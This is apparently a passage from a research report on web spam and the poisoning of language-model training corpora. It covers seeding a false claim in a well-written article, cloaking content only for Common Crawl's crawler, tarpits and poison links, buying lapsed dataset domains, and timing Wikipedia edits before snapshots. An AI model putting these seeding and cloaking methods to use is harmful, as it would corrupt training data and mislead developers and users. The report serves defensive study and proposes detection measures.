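The team repeated the test 30 times with different halves of the data, and the error rates were no higher than those in the table in about nine out of ten runs. A detector that often misjudges individual pages can still be right about most pages on a site, so its errors matter less when the scores are combined.

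The team then applied the method to 117,069 sites that Common Crawl had archived between January 2020 and July 2026, and classed 7.3 percent of them as mostly machine-written. The share was 2.0 percent among sites whose earliest sampled page dated from late 2022, 25.0 percent for early 2025 and 20.9 percent for early 2026. These pages had also passed the rule-based filter from an earlier Dolma corpus, so that step of a training pipeline would not have removed them. Such sites also made up 13.6 percent of those the team could assess from Bing's results for 10,000 how-to queries, and they ranked almost as high as the others.

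The shares are probably too low, because Binoculars misses text from the newest models. It flagged none of the test sites written with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The recent dip may therefore reflect better models rather than fewer machine-written sites, and the early 2026 figure also comes from only 2,839 sites. A commercial detector, Pangram, correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a small test that included posts from a new website builder, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

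The figures also don't describe the whole web. The team drew about 1.3 million sites at random, and only 9 percent of them had 15 pages with enough usable prose. The method would give a developer no result for the rest, and a hostile publisher could avoid assessment by putting only a few pages on each domain.

Machine-written sites are not necessarily worthless or deceptive, either. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive on 79.6 percent of the machine-written sites from Common Crawl, but also on 59.9 percent of the others. Many of the machine-written sites belonged to ordinary businesses such as plumbers and clinics, though some were plainly content farms. One group of 18 sites, whose advertising income all went to the same account, held more than 290,000 posts on subjects such as eggs, with an invented author for each site. At Demand Media's rate of $15 an article, those posts would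 have cost over $4.3 million to write.

### A good article with one false claim

A content farm's weakness is that most of its articles are poor. An attacker could instead write a clear, 1,000-word history of a bridge that cites genuine sources for nearly all of its content but credits the design to the wrong engineer, with the aim of making future models repeat the false name.

The article has 1,000 words and 999 pairs of neighbouring words, so a fastText classifier of the DCLM type averages 1,999 items. If the engineer's surname occurs ten times, replacing it changes ten words and up to 20 pairs, or up to 1.5 percent of the total. Unless the classifier gives those items unusual weight, the false article will score about the same as a true one. In Dolma 3, a high score could lead the pipeline to include the article more than once.

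FineWeb-Edu's classifier would probably do no better. Llama 3 might detect a famous error while rating pages, but the small model is trained to predict ratings, and the rating instructions reward clarity and educational value. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) found that education classifiers also give higher scores to text in an encyclopedic style. These filters can still remove crude seeded material, but they are likely to be weakest against a careful writer.

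Panda would not obviously have caught the article either. Google's 23 questions include one about factual errors and one about whether the reader would trust the information, but a reader who didn't check the sources probably would. An otherwise respectable site would not have a mass of poor pages to lower the article's ranking, and the scaled content rule would not apply to a single article. The methods search engines have used against spam are therefore little help in this case, even for search.

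One article may not be enough to change a model. If the attack needs a few hundred documents in the final corpus, the attacker has to make the same claim in hundreds of different ways, because deduplication removes near copies. An operation of that size starts to look like a content farm again, because its articles share an unusual claim and its sites may share an owner, a template or a creation date.

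Such traces can be useful even when the text contains no clues. He and Govindan found 32 machine-written sites that carried no adverts and covered different subjects, but ran on identical software with the same distinctive pieces of code. They also linked to sites in a network that sells links to improve search rankings. A quality classifier cannot detect a group like this, because text extraction removes the code before the classifier scores the pages. Developers would have to compare the sites in the raw crawl instead.

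## Doorway pages and cloaking

Comparing sites in the raw crawl helps only if the crawl contains the pages that visitors see. Spammers have long had ways to make a search engine rank one page while visitors read another. A doorway page is a public page built to rank for one query and send visitors on to another page. Cloaking means serving a crawler different content from what human visitors see.

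Suppose a plumbing firm with one office publishes 200 near-identical pages, one for each nearby town, that all lead to the same booking form. Google prohibits these doorway pages as "doorway abuse", even though its crawler and visitors get the same text. The firm would be cloaking if it sent the crawler a long guide to boiler repair and sent visitors only the booking form. Spammers often combine the two by filling a doorway page with keywords for the crawler and immediately redirecting anyone who clicks on the search result.

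Many honest sites also vary their pages by language, country or device. Google doesn't treat a paywall as cloaking if Googlebot can read the same full article as a subscriber. Castillo and Davison add that a site may reasonably give a crawler a copy without adverts or navigation menus. They reserve the term semantic cloaking for versions that differ in meaning and deceive the search engine. The marketing software company Conductor notes that Adobe and others now sell tools for serving one version of a page to people and another to AI bots. These tools are making the boundary between acceptable variation and cloaking harder to police.

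### How sites recognize crawlers

The simplest way for a site to recognise a crawler is by its user-agent string, a line of text that browsers and crawlers send with each request to identify their software. Googlebot's contains the word "Googlebot". A site can also check whether the request comes from a network address that belongs to a search company, or look at how the visitor behaves. People who arrive from a search usually click on things, and their browsers usually run scripts and report the page they came from.

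In *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, mostly Google employees, examined the trade in cloaking software. They obtained the ten packages most discussed on selected underground forums, priced from $167 to $13,188. Three packages used the same list of 54,166 crawler addresses, which its seller updated twice a day and offered for $350 a year. Another had a list of more than 51 million addresses, including those of security companies and universities. Two packages could require a visitor to click through to the next page within minutes, which defeats a crawler that saves links for later.

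### The second visit

A search company can detect cloaking by visiting a page again, disguised as a user, and comparing the two copies. Copies can also differ because the page shows fresh news or rotating adverts, so the program in Wu and Davison's *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (2006) compares up to four. It fetches the page once as a crawler and once as a browser, and if those copies differ enough, it fetches one more of each. It flags the page as possible cloaking if the two crawler copies match and the two browser copies match, but the crawler copies differ from the browser copies. A classifier then determines whether the difference is deceptive, using signs such as extra words or links in the crawler's copy.

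Castillo and Davison considered it infeasible to fetch every page several times. They suggested that search engines check only suspicious pages, or use the copies they already collect when they revisit a page.

In *Cloak and Dagger*, Wang, Savage and Voelker (2011) measured cloaking in more than 47 million search results between March and August 2011. Their program visited each page as a searcher clicking on the result, as Googlebot, and as a user arriving directly. It set aside the almost 90 percent of pages whose searcher and Googlebot copies were nearly identical. It then compared the searcher's copy of each remaining page with the snippet in the search results, because the snippet comes from what the search engine's real crawler received. Finally, it compared the HTML structure of the copies, because a page's structure changes less often than its text.

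The detection program only pretended to be Googlebot, so sites that checked IP addresses could tell it was fake. To test how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues revisited 20,000 cloaked results through Google Translate, which uses Google's own addresses. More than half of the sites were checking addresses, but the program had already caught all of them. Scammers have to show searchers the scam to make money, so if a site shows the fake Googlebot anything else, even its harmless home page, the two pages differ and the program can detect the cloaking.

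| Search engine | Cloaked results, trending terms (to 4 May) | Cloaked results, pharmacy terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.11% | 9.4% |
| Yahoo | 0.84% | 7.7% |
| Bing | 0.25% | 4.0% |

These averages cover the top 100 results for each term, but cloaking rates varied widely between terms. For "viagra 50mg canada", 61 percent of Google's results were cloaked, compared with 7 percent for the median pharmacy term. The team inspected 317 of the Google results that the program had flagged and found 29 to be harmless, although those sites did serve different content to crawlers and users.

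Search engines seem to have limited the damage from cloaking without stopping it. Nearly 40 percent of cloaked results for trending terms dropped out of Google's top 100 within a day, compared with 20 percent of all results. Some of the cloaked results may have dropped for reasons unrelated to cloaking. More than 80 percent of the cloaked pages were still cloaking a week later.

Invernizzi and colleagues built a more thorough detector. It visited each page with 11 combinations of browser, network and behaviour, including a phone on a mobile network and a desktop on a home connection. It made three visits with each combination to measure how much the page normally changed. The detector was 95.5 percent accurate on 94,946 labelled addresses. It wrongly flagged 0.9 percent of ordinary sites and missed 18 percent of those labelled as cloaking, although some of the missed sites had gone offline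 or didn't cloak.

The team then ran it on 135,577 addresses from Google results and adverts for terms that spammers often target, such as luxury brands and weight-loss products. It classed 11.7 percent of the search results and 4.9 percent of the adverts as cloaked. Both teams deliberately chose terms that attract spammers, so neither study gives a rate for the web as a whole.

### A crawler that is easy to single out

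Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, identifies itself with a name and contact link in each request. Nagel says it uses no residential proxies, which would relay its requests through home connections. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the crawler's IP address ranges as of November 2024, which cover 21 IPv4 addresses and one IPv6 block.

Common Crawl has good reasons for this openness. Other crawlers pose as CCBot, and Common Crawl's *CCBot* page explains how site owners can check whether a visit was genuine. Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for many websites, requires similar openness from operators who want their crawlers on its verified list. Each crawler needs a distinctive name, and if the operator uses a list of addresses to prove its identity, the list must be public, fixed and limited to addresses that only the operator uses. But anyone can use the same information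 to single out CCBot with a one-line rule, and Common Crawl's list of addresses is free, whereas spammers had to buy lists of search engines' addresses.

Nagel's account of the crawl doesn't mention a disguised second visit. The owner of the bridge article could therefore show CCBot the wrong engineer's name while showing readers the right one, and the archive would contain only the false version.

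Cloaking adds little for someone who seeds a corpus from an obscure site of their own, because the site has few visitors to hide the text from. It is much more useful on a site with real readers, especially a hacked one. Google warns that hackers often use cloaking to keep the site's owner from noticing the hack. Someone who broke into a local newspaper's site could add a paragraph that only CCBot receives. The newspaper's readers would never see the paragraph, so they couldn't report it, whereas a search scammer has to show the scam to some visitors, who may complain.

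CCBot's copies can also differ from what readers see when a site isn't trying to deceive anyone. Nagel notes that the crawler runs from the United States and requests pages in English, so a multilingual site may send it the English version.

### Pages meant for AI crawlers

Site owners have their own reasons for treating AI crawlers differently. When *Adversarial Web Search* was published, sites mostly got visitors in return for being crawled. According to mid-2025 Cloudflare figures cited in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a site, while OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, and some owners have gone further by feeding them decoys.

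Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) describes one such decoy, which its customers can switch on. When Cloudflare suspects that a visitor is an unauthorized AI crawler, it adds hidden links to a maze of AI-generated pages. Cloudflare preferred this to blocking because a blocked crawler's operator soon tries something else. The maze wastes the crawler's time and lets Cloudflare identify it, since hardly any person would follow four such links in a row. To avoid spreading misinformation, Cloudflare filled the pages with real scientific facts unrelated to the site.

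Crawlers that follow the rules should mostly avoid the links in Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth. Cloudflare does not show them to verified crawlers, and its *AI Labyrinth* documentation, updated in August 2026, says the links carry "nofollow" tags, which CCBot respects.

Other decoys are more hostile, meant to damage models as well as defend against unwanted crawling. In January 2025, a developer known as Aaron released Nepenthes, a "tarpit" that traps crawlers in an endless maze of files. It can also feed them gibberish designed to poison models, Ars Technica reported in *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* (2025). Aaron hoped to raise AI companies' training costs and perhaps speed up "model collapse", the decline in quality that can occur when models train on machine-made text.

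In January 2026, an anonymous group launched Poison Fountain, an open attempt at corpus seeding. The group asks site owners to add hidden links that lead AI crawlers to corrupted training data, including code that passes syntax checks but gives wrong results. A site can do this by sending everyone the same page and making the link invisible, which isn't cloaking in the strict sense.

A curation pipeline should filter out most of the random gibberish among these decoys. Cloudflare's pages are fluent and might get through, but their text is accurate, if irrelevant, and would do little harm. The subtly broken code is more worrying because most of it looks right, as with the bridge article.

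Crawlers will fetch worthless pages in bulk. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes a website for a fictitious company with a practically endless supply of generated pages. Without cloaking, the site served a billion requests in five months, including 151 million from OpenAI's GPTBot and 63 million from Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Googlebot's main crawlers made fewer than 6 million. Silvers attributes the largest share, 248 million, to Alibaba's Qwen, whose crawler presented itself as a Chrome browser arriving from Google. None of this shows that the pages reached a training corpus. Common Crawl would probably take far fewer of them because it limits how much it fetches from low-ranked domains.

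The clearest demonstration of cloaking against AI involves retrieval, in which a system fetches live pages while answering a question. In October 2025, the security company SPLX tested sites that altered their pages for AI visitors. CyberScoop reported that one site, for a fictional product designer, showed people an ordinary professional biography but gave AI crawlers a version full of negative comments about the designer. According to The Hacker News (2025), this requires only a trivial check of the user-agent string. The same check would work on CCBot, although the results would take much longer to appear and be harder to trace.

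### Checking without a name tag

A developer who starts from Common Crawl already has the crawler's copy of each page. To look for cloaking, the developer could visit the page again as an ordinary user and compare the two versions. The visit should come from an American IP address with English browser settings, or multilingual sites would appear to be cloaking. It should also come soon after the crawl, because pages and domain owners change.

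Checking everything would take many visits and produce many false alarms. A typical crawl reaches 35 million domains by Nagel's figures, so even one page per domain means 35 million pages to check. Invernizzi and colleagues' detector made 33 visits per page, which would add up to more than a billion visits. If one domain in a thousand cloaks on the page chosen, a check as accurate as their detector would catch about 28,700 of the 35,000 cloaking domains but also flag about 315,000 that don't cloak, so roughly eleven in twelve flags would be wrong. Checking only pages that already look suspicious, as Castillo and Davison advised for search, would be much more practical.

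Consent is the more difficult problem. Castillo and Davison acknowledge that a crawler posing as a regular user breaks widely accepted rules. Site owners rely on crawlers' names to decide which ones may copy their pages. According to Dark Visitors' *What Is CCBot?* page, 22 percent of the top 1,000 websites block CCBot. A developer who used disguised visits to get around such a block would be copying pages against the owner's wishes.

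A well-meant check for cloaking would look to a site owner like another scraper trying to evade detection, and publishers have reason to be suspicious of those. Columbia Journalism Review asked two AI browsers, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, for a subscriber-only, 9,000-word article from *MIT Technology Review*, and both retrieved it. The standard versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity could not, because the magazine had blocked the companies' crawlers. The network company Akamai reports that scrapers that evade detection generate nearly three times as much traffic as AI bots.

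Undeclared checks have a precedent in security work. Dark Reading's *Google Report* quotes members of Google's security team saying they run scanners in ways that "mimic regular user traffic" to get past cloaking on malware sites. But those scans protect the public from harmful sites, and a developer checking training data can't claim quite the same justification.

A narrow check would be easier to defend. The developer could visit only pages that CCBot had been free to fetch, visit each site only a few times, delete the new copies after comparing them, and publish the policy while keeping the addresses secret. Since the developer would already have a copy of each page, the visits wouldn't take anything new from honest sites. But site owners couldn't tell these visits from scraping, so they would have to trust the developer.

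Real users could also supply the second copy. Invernizzi and colleagues suggest that a search engine attach a short digest of the crawler's copy to each search result, so the user's browser can compare it with the page that loads. This works best for pages that people visit, but a page published only for a training crawl may have no visitors.

Disguised visits may not stay effective. *A Whole New World* (2025) recommends crawlers that vary their apparent identity to expose cloaking, but *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes how AI agents can reveal themselves through their network traffic and how they interact with a page, even when they don't declare a name. Comparing copies of a page would also miss a false claim that the site shows to everyone.

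### Doorways without clicks

In a training crawl, a doorway page has no visitor to redirect. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, does not run scripts, so script-based redirects don't work on it and Common Crawl archives the doorway's own text. If the server redirects the crawler, Common Crawl stores the response separately from its page captures, and the doorway adds no text to the main archive. Archived doorway text can still matter because a set of doorways repeats one message across many pages and perhaps many domains.

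Deduplication can remove much of that repetition. Castillo and Davison describe a common method that breaks each page into overlapping sequences of, say, five words. The similarity of two pages is the number of distinct sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences that appear in either page.

Suppose two of the plumbing firm's pages are each 300 words long and identical except for the name of the town. Each page has 296 five-word sequences. If the name occurs six times, well spaced, changing it alters 30 of them. The pages then share 266 of their 326 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.82. A pipeline that treats anything above 0.8 as a near copy could reduce all 200 pages to one. If the name occurs twelve times, the similarity falls to 236/356, or 0.66, and the pipeline could keep all 200.

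Search spammers had little reason to vary their doorway pages more than a search engine required. Someone planting pages in a training corpus could have a language model rewrite every page, but the HTML might still show that the pages are related. Castillo and Davison describe a method that removes a page's text and the names of its HTML elements, leaving only the pattern of brackets and other symbols. Pages with similar patterns probably come from the same template, even if their wording differs. Thousands of unrelated sites use the same popular templates, so a developer would also need other evidence.

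## Spam that borrows a trusted site's reputation

Spammers can use the reputation of a site someone else has built instead of building up their own. Their pages then rank as if they came from a site that search engines already rate highly. The main methods differ in how much the site's owner agrees to.

Anyone can buy a domain after its owner stops paying for it, and the former owner has no say in what appears there next. A spammer can also pay a respected site to host a page, with the owner's agreement. The owner of a site with an open comment form has agreed to publish comments in general, but not the particular one a spammer posts. Hackers have no permission at all, and Google warns in its spam policy that they may add new pages or make subtle changes to old ones, which owners can easily miss.

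Comment spam is the easiest of these for a search engine to neutralise, because the spammer usually wants a link. Links in comments get no ranking credit if the site marks them as "nofollow". But the mark doesn't affect the words around the link, and most of the comments in Graf and colleagues' tests survived text extraction.

### Google's 2024 rules

In March 2024, Google introduced rules against expired domain abuse and site reputation abuse. Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed domain and filling it with content of little or no value, mainly to manipulate rankings. Google's example is a casino site on a domain that once belonged to a medical site. This can work because other sites still link to the domain after it changes hands. Google allows people to reuse an old domain for an original site meant to serve visitors.

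Site reputation abuse, also known as parasite SEO, means publishing a third party's pages on an established site so that they rank better than they would elsewhere. Google's rule against it at first covered only pages that the host had little or no part in producing, and site owners had until 5 May 2024 to prepare. Google then reviewed cases in which the host was more involved, such as licensing deals and partial ownership. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), published that November, concluded that no amount of involvement by the host made it fair to exploit the host's ranking signals, and extended the rule to pages produced under the host's oversight.

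The same post described a gentler measure, in which Google's systems look for sections of a site that are independent of its main content or very different from it, and rank them as if they were standalone sites. Suppose a page of casino reviews would rank 40th on a new domain but ranks third on a newspaper's. Separating it from the newspaper would send it back towards 40th place. A manual action, a penalty Google applies after human review, could push it lower still or remove it from the results. *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (Rijo, 2026) compares separation to withdrawing a subsidy.

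### The dispute with the European Commission

Google began enforcing the site reputation rule in Europe in January 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026). That November, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to deal fairly with businesses that depend on them. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) quotes the Commission's main concern, that the policy appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites". According to Eunews (2025), Teresa Ribera, the Commission's executive vice president, said it wanted to make sure news publishers were not losing important revenue at a difficult time.

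Google responded in *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*, giving the example of a payday lender that pays a respected website to publish its content. Users and ranking systems then treat the lender's content as if it were the respected site's own. Google argued that this pushes down sites that compete with their own content, and added that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim against the policy.

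News Media Europe's *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google's anti-spam policy* (2025) argues the publishers' side with the example of a local newspaper that hosts a sponsor's page to pay for its reporting, and calls Google's enforcement opaque. The post openly says that the newspaper is making money from its reputation, so Google and the publishers largely agree about what publishers are selling. Google has a good argument that a newspaper may sell its readers' attention but not a place in someone else's search results. But one sponsored page can sell both, and a reviewer has to guess which mattered more to the publisher.

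A breach of the Digital Markets Act can cost a company up to 10 percent of its annual worldwide turnover. On 28 August 2026, Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced that, from 30 August, manual actions under that policy would no longer affect results for users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). For those users, Google may instead separate the offending section from the rest of the site so that over time it ranks independently. Manual actions still apply elsewhere, so a page that ranks well in Germany may be missing from results in the United States. Some publishers can also take disputes to mediation. Search Engine Roundtable notes that Google had never before made the outcome of a spam policy depend on the searcher's location.

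Google still maintains that applying the Act too broadly could stop it from dealing with real threats to its search results. The Commission welcomed the "repeal" of the policy and said it would monitor its replacement, according to The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026).

Google kept the rule and still reviews sites everywhere, but it has relaxed the rule worldwide on the host's involvement. The 2024 update treated that involvement as no excuse. Under the current policy, Google's reviewers ask whether the host had enough input or editorial oversight for the content to count as part of its site. They compare the section's design and quality with the rest of the site, look for a named author or editor, and check whether the same text appears elsewhere. Google is unlikely to act against a coupon section that a publisher helps to curate and takes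 responsibility for. It would probably act against an unsigned article about CBD oil that a business magazine copied from an online marketplace and did not link from its home page.

Separation is a proportionate remedy if a page's only problem is its borrowed rank, but it works slowly. Google says a separated section doesn't immediately lose the main site's ranking signals, so a page that earns money quickly could still be profitable.

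### Lapsed domains in released datasets

People who assemble training data can also end up trusting a domain that has changed owners. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied ten image datasets whose publishers release a list of web addresses, with a caption or name for each image, but not the images, for reasons including storage costs, privacy and copyright. Developers download the images from those addresses, sometimes years later. If a domain lapses, anyone can buy it and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset from then on. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher of the list and the developer see different content at the same address.

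To measure the risk, the team looked up every domain in the datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then worked out how many images an attacker could control by buying the expired domains that offered the most images for the money.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
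|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

Older datasets are generally more exposed, but a new one can be vulnerable from the start. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1 percent of its images for under $1,000. For $60, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images.

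People were still downloading the datasets, and replacing a tiny share of the images can change how a model classifies a targeted image. The team bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, returned only error messages, and recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, choosing ones whose domains would have cost $1,000 in total, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The replacements made up only 0.00025 percent of the data, but the model misclassified the targeted image as intended 60 percent of the time.

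Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. They searched for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M, the only real match belonged to a domain speculator who returned an advert for every image. The search of LAION-400M was less conclusive, because more than four million domains had at least one altered image and the team could examine only a few thousand.

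The team advised dataset owners to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, which is a short code computed from the file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so a developer can discard any download that doesn't match. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes, and the team built an optional check into the most popular download tool. But at least three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes when the team revised the paper in 2024.

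### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

An attacker can also borrow a reputation for a few minutes. Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism quickly, but developers usually train on periodic snapshots, which preserve whatever an article contained when the software copied it. Copying of the English edition starts on the 1st and 20th of each month and goes through the articles in a predictable order at a steady pace. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when a given article would be copied to within about half an hour. A false statement added just before then would stay in the snapshot even if an editor soon removed it from the live article.

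The team used records of past edits and reversals, without making any edits themselves, to estimate that well-timed changes would have got into the snapshot for 6.5 percent of English articles. In other languages, the share ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. Nobody could alter that many articles, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts. The figures are more useful as a rough guide to the odds that a single attempt would succeed, and someone interested in one article could keep trying.

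Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, or hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Editors make about half of their reversals within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so the team calculated that waiting a day would cut the vandalism left in a snapshot to a fifth. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the vulnerability, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

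### What comes in with a trusted domain

Common Crawl is less exposed to split-view poisoning than the image datasets, because it stores the pages themselves and every developer who uses a given release gets the same text. But someone can still buy a domain before the next crawl and inherit its links from other sites, along with the harmonic centrality those links give it.

Suppose a local history society publishes an accurate account of the bridge and later lets its domain lapse. A buyer could put the whole site back online and change only the engineer's name. In a pipeline like *Olmo 3*'s, which keeps only the newest of several near-identical pages, the false version could replace the accurate one.

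A developer who trusts a domain also trusts whatever strangers can place on it. If a pipeline exempted newspapers from its filters or gave them extra weight, their sponsored pages, reader comments and text inserted by hackers would get the same treatment. Google's ranking has a similar problem because it generally presumes that a page matches the quality of the rest of its domain. Pipelines that score every document separately avoid part of the problem. A casino page on rented space in a newspaper's site doesn't score higher for being there, although a blocklist of spam sites would still miss it.

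Separate scoring doesn't help when the borrowed space is part of a page. To score a comment separately from the article above it, a developer would have to find the boundary in the HTML before extraction merges the two. Dropping all comments would be simpler, but it would also lose good text. For rented pages, some of Google's review criteria would carry over quite well. A developer can look for copies on other sites, a missing byline, or a page that nothing else on the site links to.

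Lapsed domains need a different check. Registration records often show when a domain was last bought, and Carlini and colleagues used them to search for attacks. A developer could treat a domain as a new site from the date of sale and prefer Common Crawl's captures from before then. The check needs care, because two of the domains that first looked suspicious to the team had only lapsed temporarily and still belonged to the same owners. It would also miss rented pages, comments and break-ins, because they don't change the domain's owner.

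Checking hashes guards against files that were changed after collection, but it can also discard many usable images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, though many may just have been resized or saved in another format. A hash also can't show whether a file was already malicious when the dataset's publisher first collected it. Carlini and colleagues point out that for a general web crawl there is no trusted original to compare with.

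They suggest that developers could instead rely on agreement, for example by accepting a caption only if it appears with the same image on many sites. For text, this would work best with widely known facts. It would work badly for the bridge, because the only accurate account may be on one site and an attacker could post the false name in comments on dozens of others.

Break-ins are probably the hardest to catch, because the hacked page keeps its owner, design and named author. A developer could compare each page with earlier captures and hold back new paragraphs until they had appeared in several crawls, much as Wikipedia could delay its snapshots. That would give the site's owner time to notice and remove the false text. But a paragraph shown only to Common Crawl's crawler would eventually get through, because the owner might never see it.

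## Search spam in Common Crawl and the filters inherited from spam detection

Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, so developers who train on its older crawls take in text that people wrote to fool search engines rather than language models. For several years, Common Crawl also chose its pages using data from a search company that was fighting spam. Search spam fighting and the defense of training data therefore share some history. But some practices that seem to be inherited from spam detection, especially in the rules for filtering text, may only be similar to it.

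### How Common Crawl chose its pages

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007 after working at Google. According to Baack, he thought Google's data gave it too great an advantage, and Common Crawl was meant to give researchers and small companies similar web data. By late 2011 Common Crawl had identified 15 billion web addresses and downloaded the 5 billion pages ranked most important by its own version of PageRank.

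In 2011, Common Crawl did not remove spam. Its *Answers to Recent Community Questions* (2011) explains that it was unclear whether spam should be removed, since anyone building a spam filter needs a crawl that contains spam. The organization also lacked the staff to check a filter's accuracy, and it knew that automatic filters sometimes mark legitimate pages as spam.

A year later, in December 2012, Common Crawl (2012) announced that the search engine blekko would donate its ranking data on 140 million websites and 22 billion pages. The stated purpose was to improve the crawl while avoiding "webspam, porn, and the influence of excessive SEO". Blekko, founded in 2007, employed human editors to keep spam out of its results. According to Nagel's account of the crawler, from 2013 to 2016 it fetched pages from lists of donated addresses instead of following links to find new ones. For much of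 that time, blekko's selection of pages worth crawling therefore largely determined what entered the archive.

The oldest crawl in the *Olmo 3* pool dates from mid-2013, so the model, released in late 2025, probably learned from pages that an anti-spam search engine had helped select twelve years earlier.

After IBM bought blekko in 2015, donations of URLs from other sources were too small to supply the crawler. Common Crawl had to find pages itself again, but a crawler that simply follows links picks up a lot of link spam. Baack reports that Common Crawl followed the example of Common Search, a non-profit search engine, and began ranking domains by harmonic centrality, which gives higher scores to domains that others can reach through few links. Common Crawl chose this measure because its staff thought it avoided spam better than other link scores.

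### The 2017 spam cluster

Spam still flooded Common Crawl's list of known sites under the new ranking. *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs Aug/Sept/Oct 2017* (Nagel, 2017) described a link graph of 5.1 billion hosts, of which possibly half or more belonged to link spam clusters. A host is a full site name such as news.example.com, so one domain can have many. Common Crawl identified 300,000 spam domains with a total of 2.25 billion hosts, an average of 7,500 each. Yet these domains supplied only 56 million of the 3.6 billion pages in the October crawl, or less than 2 percent.

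The shares differ so much because the graph includes every host that a crawled page links to, even if the crawler never visited it. Spammers can create hosts at almost no cost with wildcard DNS, a setting that makes every possible name under a domain work. In an example from Cui and colleagues, each page on a site links to 1,000 random host names, so after three steps the crawler has a billion addresses waiting. Early versions of their crawler regularly got stuck this way. Common Crawl also has to make a network lookup and request a robots.txt file for each new host, even if it then fetches few pages there.

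*November 2017 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2017) describes Common Crawl's first active measures against link spam, which it took because of the cluster. Until then, the organization had avoided spam only by steering its crawler towards relevant pages. It now began to penalize the spam domains it had found, so that they would not dominate future crawls. Its reasons were technical, and the same post still called spam "a valid object of research". Common Crawl continues to suggest link spam detection as a use for the graphs it publishes.

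By 2023, avoiding spam had become a priority for Common Crawl. Its director told Baack that the crawler could enter a network of parked domains and end up spending 80 percent of its effort on "junk pages trying to sell you blenders and stuff". Staff monitored the crawl and intervened by hand only to deal with spam.

Common Crawl argued in 2017 that spam should not affect language research as long as it made up a very low percentage of documents. This is plausible for assorted adverts, which are likely to have diffuse effects on a model, but less so for corpus seeding. If a few hundred documents are enough for an attack, they would be a negligible fraction of the 56 million spam pages in that crawl, so a low overall percentage of spam would not rule the attack out.

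### Nagel's detection rule

Spam clusters change quickly, so Common Crawl needed a way to detect them with almost no labelled examples. Nagel's talk describes a rule that looks for a mismatch between a domain's importance and its size. Let r be the domain's harmonic centrality rank, with 1 the most central, and n its number of known subdomains. The rule sorts domains by

score = log₂(r × n)

A popular blogging service has millions of subdomains but a rank near 1, while an obscure personal site has a rank in the tens of millions but only one or two subdomains. An obscure domain with a huge number of subdomains gets a very high score. The logarithm is base 2, so each extra point means the product has doubled. The first three rows below come from Nagel's example, a graph from mid-2021, and the last is an invented site for comparison.

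| Domain | Centrality rank (r) | Subdomains (n) | Score | Place on the list of suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6suqmv2.site | 33,827,380 | 993,576 | 44.93 | 1 |
| blogspot.com | 24 | 5,176,495 | 26.89 | 2,371,148 |
| wordpress.com | 18 | 5,913,686 | 26.67 | 2,767,418 |
| An obscure site with one host | 60,000,000 | 1 | 25.84 | – |

Blogspot has five times as many subdomains as the top suspect, but its product is about 270,000 times smaller. The cut-off for spam has to be far above Blogspot's score, because more than two million domains score higher and many of them are probably harmless. For example, a legitimate site ranked 60 millionth with three subdomains would score 27.4. Once the rule has flagged a few members of a cluster, Common Crawl can find the others by looking for a group of domains that can all reach one another through links.

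The rule works well for protecting the crawler from domains that swamp it with hosts, but it would not detect the owner of 1,000 small farm sites. If each site had one host and ranked around 60 millionth, each would score lower than Blogspot, and unless the sites linked to one another, there would be no cluster to find.

### Spam features from 2006

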